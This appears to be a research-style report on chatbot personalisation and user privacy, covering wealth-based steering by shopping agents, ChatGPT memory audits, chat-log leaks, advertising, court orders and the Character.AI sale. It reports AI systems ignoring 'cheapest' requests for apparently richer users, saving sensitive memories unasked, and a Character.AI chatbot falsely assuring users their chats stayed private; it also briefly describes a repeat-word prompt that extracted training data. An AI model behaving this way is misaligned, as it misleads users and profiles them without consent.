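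Richer travellers may well want better seats, so a price gap does not prove that anyone was harmed. The evidence of harm is clearer where users asked for the cheapest option. In those cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to richer users and $128 to poorer ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 followed the request much more closely, with gaps of about $20. Agents that recommended a more expensive flight rarely mentioned considering anything besides price. A spending limit in dollars worked better than the word "cheapest" and nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

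Agents could infer wealth from emails when they had no profile to consult. With the full inbox, the average gap on flights was about a third of the gap with direct access to the profile. Reading fewer emails sometimes made the gap larger. For Claude Opus 4.8, it was $248 after two emails and $59 with the full inbox. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that agents limited to two emails open the financial ones first, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in 97% of such trials.

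Blocking the financial part of the profile removed most of the gap, leaving less than $20 on flights. Blocking other parts usually had little effect, though hiding employment increased GPT-5.5's gap on insurance by 40%. The users were either clearly rich or clearly poor, and each trial was a single request with no memory of earlier sessions, so the effect in ordinary use could be smaller or larger. GPT-5-nano also looked up the users' finances, but its flight recommendations hardly changed, so access does not always lead to steering.

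## What people tell chatbots and what the services store

Most of the users in those tests were invented, and a language model generated what they said. Logs of real conversations show what people type, and the records users can download from ChatGPT also show some of what it saved about them.

### Why searching for names and numbers misses so much

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users got free access to the models in return for letting researchers share their chats. The team sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per IP address. They used a commercial Microsoft program to find names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifying details, and GPT-4 to label each conversation's task and any sensitive topics.

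A program that searched for personal details in WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, found some in more than 70% of queries, even though the dataset's curators had already tried to remove them. It flagged 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, presumably because people paste in whole letters or files without taking out the names.

The 70% figure overstates how much people revealed about themselves. Most of the flagged items were names of people and organisations, and the program couldn't distinguish a user's own name from a fictional character's. It also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. The strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were all something else, mostly access codes for software, which are also worth protecting.

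The program also missed a great deal because it looks for text with a recognisable form. One person asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for microdosing, a question that reveals drug use but contains no name or account number. Others asked for erotic stories that revealed their sexual preferences, or pasted in work emails about a negotiation. GPT-4 found such sensitive topics in almost 15% of queries. When the researchers checked 20 flagged conversations for each topic, GPT-4 was right 87% of the time on average. Because they checked only flagged conversations, they could not tell how many sensitive ones GPT-4 missed.

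WildChat's users may also differ from other chatbot users. They had agreed to share their chats, which may have made some of them more careful. But they needed no account, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some used the service for things that could have got them banned by OpenAI.

### Donated ChatGPT histories

European law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and researchers now pay ChatGPT users to request their records and donate them. These users didn't know when they were typing that a researcher would read their messages, so the research could not have changed what they wrote. But people with embarrassing chat histories can decline to donate them, which could affect who takes part.

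For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people in the United States and four European countries, each of whom had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. GPT-4o labelled 35% of the conversations as containing personal data, most often about places, family and friends, health, work projects and feelings. These labels were right 79% of the time in a sample that the researchers labelled themselves.

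Other collections give different rates, partly because researchers count different things. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) covers 1.24 million messages. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, looked only for health information, in conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
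|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Queries with any name, number or other identifier | Over 70% |
| Karnam and colleagues | Conversations with personal data | 35% |
| Karnam and colleagues | User messages with personal data | 22% |
| *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* | User messages with personal information | 34.5% |
| Zaman and Hoque | Conversations with health information | 21% |

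The health figure depends heavily on how health is defined. About 40% of the conversations that Zaman and Hoque counted as health-related were in a category for age, sex or occupation mentioned as background to a health question, and another quarter were about diet, exercise and sleep. Active symptoms accounted for 16%, and stigmatised matters such as mental health, sexually transmitted infections and drug use for 8%. These last two groups make up about 5% of all the conversations, or some 9,000 conversations from about a thousand people.

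*Inferential Privacy Leakage* found personal information throughout ChatGPT users' histories, not only in their first conversations. Karnam and colleagues found that the kinds of personal data people disclosed became more varied over time. The share of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. That rise may partly reflect heavier use, since people who use a chatbot more are more likely to treat it as a companion at least once. Companionship made up a much smaller share of the average donor's messages, rising from 5.7% to 9.1%.

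The laboratories' own reports suggest less personal use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues from OpenAI and several universities, put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and games and role play at 0.4%. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of conversations as emotional or personal. Among Karnam and colleagues' donors, 5.7% of conversations were about mental health and 6.4% were role play. These donors were heavy users, which may explain part of the difference.

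A conversation's topic is also a poor guide to what the user reveals in it. A request for help with a cover letter counts as writing, but the letter may contain the user's name, employer and reasons for leaving the last job. Users could therefore be disclosing personal data in a third of their conversations even if the laboratories' figures are correct.

### What ChatGPT saved about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT saved about 80 people, using records from the same collection of 300 donors. ChatGPT saved memories by calling an internal tool named "bio", which left a standard confirmation in the record. The researchers searched for those confirmations, then read the saved text and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 people, an average of about 32 each.

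The researchers searched that last message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save", "add to memory" and "forget" to decide whether the user had asked ChatGPT to save a memory. Only 84 messages contained one of these terms, so ChatGPT saved 96% of the memories without a detected request.

This test would miss "From now on, call me Sam", a request to remember something that contains none of the listed terms, and would wrongly count "I can't remember the name of that film", which contains one. Dash and colleagues list only English terms, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the test had missed two-thirds of the requests, ChatGPT would still have saved 88% of the memories without being asked.

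Zaman and Hoque's larger audit supports the finding. They searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found no request behind 95% of 7,051 memories from 766 users. ChatGPT can show a notice when it saves something, but the notice did not always appear when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature.

OpenAI's rules allowed ChatGPT to save memories unasked, as its help page at the time said that it might save useful details without being asked. The contents of some memories are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statements. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the memories using the GDPR's definitions and a list of mental states from psychology.

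| Kind of information | Share of memories | Share of people with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data | 7% | 54% |
| Health | about 4% | 35% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

Most of the "psychological information" was probably less intimate than the term suggests. The term covers anything about what a person wants, feels, intends, believes, knows or perceives. Nearly three-quarters of these memories recorded a desire, which includes ordinary preferences and goals. One memory recorded that a user had not known what a Gantt chart was. Others were much more private, such as one about a fear of failure in career decisions and another about feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

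According to OpenAI, ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. But about 144 of the 2,050 memories (7%) contained special-category data, and the researchers detected only 84 requests to remember something. Even if all 84 had concerned sensitive information, about 60 sensitive memories would have been stored without a detected request.

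That calculation relies on GPT-4o's labels, which were not very accurate for personal data. When two of the researchers labelled 100 English memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time on average. If GPT-4o's personal data labels were wrong for 26% of memories and all the errors ran in one direction, the true share with personal data could be as low as 2% or as high as 54%. The errors probably cancel out to some extent, so 28% is a reasonable but imprecise estimate. The psychological labels were more reliable, with 93% agreement between GPT-4o and the researchers.

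The sample is small and skewed. Almost three-quarters of the 80 donors were men, two-thirds were under 35, and nearly all lived in the United States or Europe. They were also regular users who were willing to sell researchers their chat histories, so they may worry less about privacy than other people do.

### Whether the memories were true

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. They measured this as the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's earlier messages or in previous memories, which is a generous test. When one person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". Only "Nirvana" appears in the request, but somebody who has chatted for two years has probably typed "user" and "likes" before. All three words would then count as grounded, although the person never claimed to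 like the band. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

In a better test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unfair because the supporting text was in an uploaded file that GPT-4o was not given. Overall, ChatGPT's memories were fairly faithful to what users had told it, which makes them more useful but also more damaging if they leak.

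A stored memory can match what the user wrote and still mislead later. Zaman and Hoque describe ChatGPT recording temporary complaints as lasting facts, such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". The entry has no end date, even though the cough may be gone in a week.

Their own figures give little support to their broader claim that memory disproportionately retains the riskiest health details. Their model rated 3.6% of memories as high or extreme privacy risks, the same share as for conversations. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memories. The headline finding that 41% of memories contained health information is also doubtful. At most 18% of all memories scored above the lowest risk level, which stands for no privacy risk, so more than half of the memories with health information must have received that lowest score.

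### Rewriting a message before sending it

Dash and colleagues also built a tool, Attribution Shield, to help users reveal less. It works in three steps:

1. An open-weight model reads the user's message and predicts the memory that ChatGPT would save.
2. The tool warns the user if the predicted memory is sensitive.
3. It suggests a more general version of the message. For example, it might turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

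The researchers trained one version on about 87 examples from five users and gave another version ten examples in its prompt. Two of the researchers then compared the predicted memories with those ChatGPT had saved. They rated 78% of the trained version's predictions and 84% of the prompted version's as very similar.

The researchers tested the rewriting on only about 36 messages. GPT-4o rated the new wording as revealing less about the user than the original in 94% of cases for the trained version and in all cases for the prompted one. The researchers thought the answers remained as useful in 87% of cases for the trained version and 91% for the prompted one. They did not check whether ChatGPT saved less after receiving the rewritten messages.

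The rewritten message still arrives from the user's account. The new wording gives the user some deniability, since someone who asks for strategies for quitting cannabis may be a worried parent or a student writing an essay, but a model that reads several such questions could make a good guess about why the user is asking. Rewriting also fails when the answer depends on personal details. One user listed her age, weight and symptoms and asked whether she might have diabetes. The trained model changed this to a general question about how to tell whether someone has diabetes from their data and symptoms, which removed the details needed for a useful answer.

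### How memory changed after the audits

Both audits counted memories that ChatGPT had saved one at a time, and the donated records end in early 2026. In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing the list of saved memories with the summary written by its background process, starting with paying users in the United States, though some users can switch back. The 96% figure doesn't apply to the new system, because ChatGPT now routinely draws on past chats and may have no separate saving step that a user could request. An earlier form of the background process was already running when the donors were chatting, and neither audit captured the information it had gathered.

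To estimate roughly what wider collection might mean, Dash and colleagues used their prediction models to generate the memories that ChatGPT could have saved from messages that had not triggered one. The share of memories with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. The increase in the number of memories is more important, as the donors had sent about 23,000 messages in the conversations where ChatGPT saved 2,050 memories.

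### Viewing, switching off and deleting memories

The three largest American chatbot providers let users inspect and delete at least some of what their chatbots store in memory. The table draws on the companies' help pages, including Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
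|---|---|---|---|
| What users can view | A summary that may omit details, and sources under some answers | A list of topics, each of which they can read and edit | Facts they asked Gemini to save, and past chats |
| Switching memory off | Past chats remain, and ChatGPT can learn from them if memory is switched on again | Pausing keeps the memories, resetting deletes them | Separate settings cover past chats, connected apps and saved facts |
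| Removing one fact | Delete the memory, the chat and any file or app connection that contains it | Delete the topic and the chat | Delete every chat that contains it and disconnect any app that does |
| A chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

Some of the controls do less than their names suggest. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes the chatbot less likely to bring a subject up, but OpenAI says this doesn't delete the source. The setting might keep Maria's dialysis out of a conversation that a colleague could see, but the information would stay on OpenAI's servers. Even after a user deletes a saved memory, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days.

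Google lets users switch off personalisation for a single Gemini chat. Gemini then answers without using information about them, but Google still saves the chat and can use it to personalise a later one. Users who don't want a private question to affect later answers need a temporary chat. Gemini also uses past chats by default, even for people who decline to connect their other Google apps, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*.

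Gemini users can stop Google from keeping their chats for more than 72 hours by turning off the Keep Activity setting, which is on by default for adults. They then lose access to Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several other services through Gemini. If the setting is on, Google deletes chats after 18 months unless the user picks a different period.

Anthropic differs most from other services in how it treats sensitive subjects. Memory is on by default for personal accounts, but Claude does not save topics such as health, religion, politics or ethnicity unless the user turns on a separate setting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* suggests turning on this setting so that Claude can allow for a gluten allergy in recipes. With the setting on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. It never saves criminal history, immigration status or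 government ID numbers, even if the user asks.

Under this policy, Claude should not save Maria's dialysis schedule unless she opts in. It might still save that she is busy on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings, because that looks like an ordinary fact about her working week. Filtering by subject can miss such clues, just as searching for names and numbers can. The companies' pages describe only how the controls should work, and Dash and colleagues' findings on ChatGPT's health memories are a reason to have outsiders check whether they do.

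### Motives, silences and preferences

A log contains what somebody typed but rarely the reason. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), one student described typing long "brain dumps" when overwhelmed, to feel that somebody was listening. The student had told ChatGPT about fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. Another student had noticed friends and family doing much the same but had never felt the need. A researcher with only the first student's log would see the fears but could not tell whether the student trusted OpenAI, had forgotten about it or had nobody else to tell. Mireshghallah and colleagues add that the log also doesn't show whether users think they are talking to the chatbot, the company or the researchers.

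Researchers can easily read motives into such data. In Zaman and Hoque's table, high-risk health information appears in 3.2% of conversations in both Pakistan and India, and in 3.4% in Nigeria. Only Brazil stands out, at 5.5%. Yet Zaman and Hoque write that Pakistani users almost never shared such information, and suggest that these users keep it within the family. They attribute Brazil's higher share to long waits in public healthcare, which is plausible, but they did not ask the donors.

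Logs also leave out whatever people decided not to type. In Dash and colleagues' audit, 35% of people had health information in their saved memories. The other 65% may have been healthy, may have been ill but not mentioned it, or may have mentioned an illness that ChatGPT didn't save. Nobody can calculate how often people withhold health information without knowing how many had something to disclose. Donors could also have deleted their most private chats before requesting their records.

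The logs also don't show whether people wanted a personalised chatbot. At least 25 of the 65 people with saved memories had asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something, so they knew about the feature. The other 40 may have been pleased with what ChatGPT remembered, or may never have found the setting. The people who donated these histories also did not say how much they worried about privacy, so their records can't show whether they disclosed more than their attitudes would suggest.

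## What has happened to data given to chatbots

Chatbot conversations have reached people they were not meant for through accidental publication, insecure databases, company advertising and court orders. In December 2026, a bankrupt company was also trying to sell its users' chat histories. Personalisation caused few of these events, but it sometimes increased the amount of data that could be exposed.

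### Shared conversations in search results

Most chatbots have a share button that copies a conversation to its own web address so the user can send someone the link. Search engines have repeatedly listed these copies.

| Chatbot | Reported | Conversations found | How they became searchable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Summer 2025 | Over 4,500 in one count, almost 100,000 in another | Users chose an option that made the chat discoverable |
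| Grok | August 2025 | More than 370,000 | The share button created a page that search engines could read |
| Claude | July 2026 | No published total | According to Anthropic, somebody had posted the links publicly |

ChatGPT's option to make chats discoverable came with a notice that they could appear in search results. Fortune (2025) reported that Google still indexed some highly personal conversations. OpenAI withdrew the option, calling it a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). Some users may have wanted an audience, and others may not have read the notice, so the number of indexed chats is weak evidence of how much users cared about privacy.

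The Claude case came to light when Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared chats. The chats included work notes and erotica, and some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, according to *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic said that nobody could guess the links and that it did not give search engines a list of them. The company told Axios that a chat becomes searchable only after someone posts its link where a search engine can see it, such as a forum (*Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026). The person who posts the link may not be the one who wrote the chat. Many of the pages were still open to anyone with the link after the search phrase stopped working.

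Personalisation did not cause these chats to become public. It could still make a future case worse, because a shared link shows only one conversation, but a personalised answer can contain facts the user didn't type in that conversation. If Maria shared her Lisbon itinerary with a friend, the copy would include the advice about a dialysis clinic, although she had asked only for a five-day itinerary.

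### Meta AI's public feed

Meta launched a separate app for its assistant, Meta AI, in April 2025. The app's "Discover" feed let people browse other users' conversations. By June, journalists at the BBC and TechCrunch had found posts about medical complaints and legal trouble, some under usernames that led to the poster's other social media accounts.

Meta said that chats were private by default and that a user had to press two buttons to publish one. It later added a clearer warning. Some people probably misunderstood where the second button would send the conversation. Someone who presses "share" in a chatbot may expect to choose a recipient, as in most messaging apps. The app's design caused the problem, which could also have occurred with a chatbot that had no information about its users.

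### Unprotected databases

In October 2026, the security publication Cybernews found an open storage system belonging to 302.ai, an aggregator that gives access to many AI models. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, gives a slightly higher file count and also attributes the leak to a database left unprotected on the internet. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal copied the files. Choosing a model for its maker's good security would have given a user little protection if the aggregator kept its own copy of the chat.

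Companion apps hold more intimate material. A year earlier, Cybernews reported that the developer of Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat had left more than 43 million messages from about 400,000 users on an open server, along with private photographs and videos. Poor security caused both leaks. Personalisation probably made the companion-app leak larger, because a companion that is supposed to remember a relationship needs its past messages. It isn't clear that personalisation played any part in the other leak.

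OpenAI had a smaller failure in March 2023, when a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. ChatGPT had no memory feature then, so personalisation was not involved. The same bug today might reveal a summary of a person's life, although no such leak has come to light at any of the largest providers.

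These reports show that strangers could read the conversations, but not that an employer rejected someone or an insurer raised a premium because of a leaked chat.

### Training on conversations

Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). All six companies appeared to train models on users' chats by default, and four seemed to include children's chats. Some appeared to keep chats indefinitely. The researchers had to piece this together from 28 documents, because the main privacy policies often left out important details. These documents describe what companies permit themselves to do, so the researchers couldn't tell from them which conversations went into a particular model.

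Anthropic was an exception until the autumn of 2025, when it began asking personal users whether it could train on their chats. The setting was on by default, and agreeing let Anthropic keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) still described training on conversations as common among AI companies. Business accounts usually have stronger protection.

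The danger is that a model might repeat one person's words to another. Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen with text from the web. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began to produce passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. They did not recover anyone's private chats. Their result makes such a leak technically plausible, but it is not among the documented cases.

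A company can pool chats for training without personalising its answers, so personalisation does not cause this risk. It can increase the risk indirectly, though, if people reveal more to a chatbot that seems to know them.

### Advertising

Companies can also use the information that chatbots need for personalisation to target advertisements. On December 16, 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups and advertisements for boots. People could adjust their advertising preferences, but they could keep AI chats out of the system only by not chatting with Meta's AI. The change did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea at launch.

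Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people advertisements. The list closely follows the special categories in the GDPR. It leaves out money trouble, divorce and grief, all of which would interest some advertisers. The promise also depends on Meta recognising a sensitive subject, and Maria's request for low-potassium recipes looks like a conversation about cooking rather than health.

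OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. The company said it would match advertisements to the subject of the conversation and, if the user left personalisation on, to past chats and memories. It said advertisers would receive totals, such as the number of clicks, and would not see conversations. It also said advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

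These rules stop advertisers from reading users' chats, but advertisers can still learn about users from their clicks. A lender that advertises in conversations about debt, for example, can guess that anyone who clicks its advertisement was discussing debt. Users also have to trust that the company will keep answers separate from advertisements, even though it now earns money from both.

Personalisation is most clearly responsible for advertising, among the practices described so far, because tailoring the advertisements is itself the new use of the data. It is less certain whether this has harmed anyone. Companies have announced that they target advertisements this way, but there is no known case yet of a chatbot's advertisers exploiting somebody's illness or debts. Priyanshu and colleagues measured price differences between richer and poorer invented users, but in tests with no paying advertiser.

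### The New York Times case

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement over the use of its articles. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and the evidence was in users' conversations with the chatbot.

In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most software built on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It exempted the Enterprise and Edu versions and business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing anything. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. Under the order, users of the covered versions could not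 make OpenAI erase a conversation, even though deleting it removed it from their screen.

The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the remaining data, from April to September 2025.

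The plaintiffs also asked for a sample of 20 million conversations. In January 2026, district judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand them over. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying information, and an existing court order restricted how the plaintiffs could use the material. Stein also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls, because users had "voluntarily submitted" them to OpenAI.

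That distinction is sound, since nobody tricked these users into typing, but they volunteered their words to a chatbot, not to a newspaper's lawyers. On Nissenbaum's account of privacy, the change of recipient matters even when the first disclosure was voluntary. Removing names also protects people less than it might seem, because the models that Staab and colleagues tested could still infer a lot about writers from their text after a program had removed the obvious details.

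In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They were anonymous and OpenAI had only recently discovered them, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*. They were especially useful to the plaintiffs because they dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

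OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one per 830,000 chats. The figure comes from one side of the dispute, and Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations have accused OpenAI of deleting logs and concealing tools that could have searched them. Both sides had asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, and in November 2026 they were waiting for his ruling, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

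The plaintiffs wanted to find copied articles, and a chatbot without memory would have produced the same logs, so personalisation did not cause the dispute. But the case shows that a court order can override a company's promise to delete data. The longer a service keeps someone's history to tailor its answers, the more of it a future order can cover.

Chats can also become evidence against the user. In February 2026, another New York judge, Jed Rakoff, ruled that a fraud defendant, Bradley Heppner, could not stop prosecutors from using documents he had made with Claude while thinking through his defence. Rakoff held that the exchanges lacked the confidentiality that legal privilege requires, because Claude was not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities. Investigators had seized the documents from Heppner himself, so keeping the agent's memory on his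 own laptop instead of a company's server would not have helped him.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented personalities, from video game heroes to therapists. It had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a government filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The company entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale.

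The first offer for Character.AI's assets in its bankruptcy sale was $10 million, from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected its bid. The offer covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of which belonged to people registered as minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the offer also included location data and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned internally.

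Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. Duncan (2026) reports in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the terms then on offer would not have required the buyer to delete a user's data on request. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer.

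Users could hardly have known how private their chats were. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and said parts of it suggested the company could sell at least some chats. Yet when users asked a Character.AI chatbot whether their conversations were private, it could reply, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." A user who relied on that answer would have badly underestimated the risk term in the privacy calculus without being careless.

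American bankruptcy law gives such users some protection. A bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids passing on personal information can't sell that information unless the court first hears from a consumer privacy ombudsman and then approves the sale. The court in this case has ordered an ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to North Carolina's attorney general, whose statement appears in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

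Smirks and Pangs later raised its offer to more than $32 million and won the auction, Character.AI announced on December 2. The deal no longer includes accounts of people under 18. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says that adult users' information is moving with the platform so that they can keep their characters and chat histories. The court was due to hear the matter on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete the sale at the end of the month. Until then, adults could still download their data and delete their accounts.

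Personalisation greatly increased the amount of user data Character.AI had for sale, though it did not bankrupt the company. Character.AI built its product on conversations that run for weeks or months and stored every exchange, as TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* points out. The company also defends the transfer by pointing to this stored history. A search engine could change owners and discard its old queries without most users noticing, but a companion chatbot that lost its history would respond to a long-time user as if they had never talked. Misuse of the chats by the new owner is still only a possibility.

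### What European law requires of personalisation

Three rules in the GDPR apply directly to a chatbot that remembers its users. One is purpose limitation, which requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. To judge whether a new use is compatible, the company must consider how the new purpose relates to the old one, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. Using Maria's schedule to plan her holiday is probably lawful on this point if the service told her that it stores her data to tailor later answers, but using the schedule to sell her insurance would be a different purpose.

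Data minimisation limits a company to the data that is necessary for its purpose. A purpose as broad as "personalising your experience" weakens this limit, because almost any fact might help with some future request. Liu and colleagues found that three records gave 90% of the available improvement, so a regulator could reasonably ask why a service needs to send its model a whole history rather than a few relevant notes.

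The Court of Justice of the European Union has applied these principles to Meta's social networks. In 2023, it held that a company can't justify personalised content as part of its contract with users unless the service could not work without it, and it doubted that Meta's personalisation met that test. In 2024, it ruled that a social network may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. Neither case concerned a chatbot. The contract argument is stronger for an agent than for a news feed, since a user who asks for a holiday plan has asked for something that depends on facts about her.

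Special-category data needs a further justification, most often the user's explicit consent. Typing an illness into a chat box does not clearly count as explicit consent, because the user has to agree expressly to the processing and may have sent the message for another reason.

Inferred traits can also be special-category data. The court's 2022 ruling on facts revealed indirectly would cover an inference that someone is on dialysis, drawn from their recipes and busy mornings. In the 2023 Meta case, the court added that the prohibition applies even if the information is wrong or the company was not trying to learn it. A chatbot's mistaken guess that someone is Muslim can therefore be special-category data. A strict reading of these rulings is very hard to comply with, because nearly any long conversation hints at somebody's health or beliefs. Regulators have not settled how strong a hint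 must be to count.

People can generally ask for a copy of what a company has inferred about them and have errors corrected. Their right to move data to a competitor covers the data they provided, but European regulators' guidance excludes what the company inferred from it. A user who switches chatbots can use this right to transfer her messages, but not the profile the old company built from them.

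### Replika and the American inquiry

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has taken the strongest regulatory action against a companion chatbot. In February 2023, it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and, at the time of the 2023 order, had no means of checking users' ages. The Garante also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

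A chatbot with no memory could have broken all these rules, but personalisation made the breaches more serious because Replika was sold as a companion that learned about its user's moods and feelings. The Garante fined the company for failing to meet legal duties and did not have to prove that any particular person had suffered.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is at an earlier stage. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement, and how they use or share what people tell the chatbots. It issued the orders under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its earlier inquiry into social media and video services took almost four years to produce a report, from December 2020 to September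 2024. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, put its users' conversations up for auction about a year after it received the FTC's questions.

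## Experiments on what makes people disclose to a chatbot

Logs and leaks show what people have told chatbots, but not what would have made them say less. Experiments can test this by changing one thing at a time, such as whether people think they are talking to a machine or how sympathetic the agent sounds. The results depend heavily on how researchers measure disclosure. Some measure stated willingness by asking people how willing they would be to reveal something, while others measure actual disclosure by examining what people reveal in a real conversation. The two can differ, so researchers can't assume that a result about stated willingness also holds for behaviour.

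### Machines and human listeners

The best-known evidence that people open up to machines comes from *It's Only a Computer* (2014), by Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California. The researchers had 239 adults talk to a virtual interviewer, an animated woman who asked about their health and mood. They told some participants that a computer was running the interview and others that a person was controlling it remotely. Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing and less effort to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

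These participants answered real questions about themselves, which makes the result stronger than one from an imagined conversation. But the observers judged how open people seemed and did not count the facts they revealed. The experiment also changed only one risk, the embarrassment of having a person listen. Talking to a computer reduces that risk, but it doesn't make it any less likely that an employer will read the transcript.

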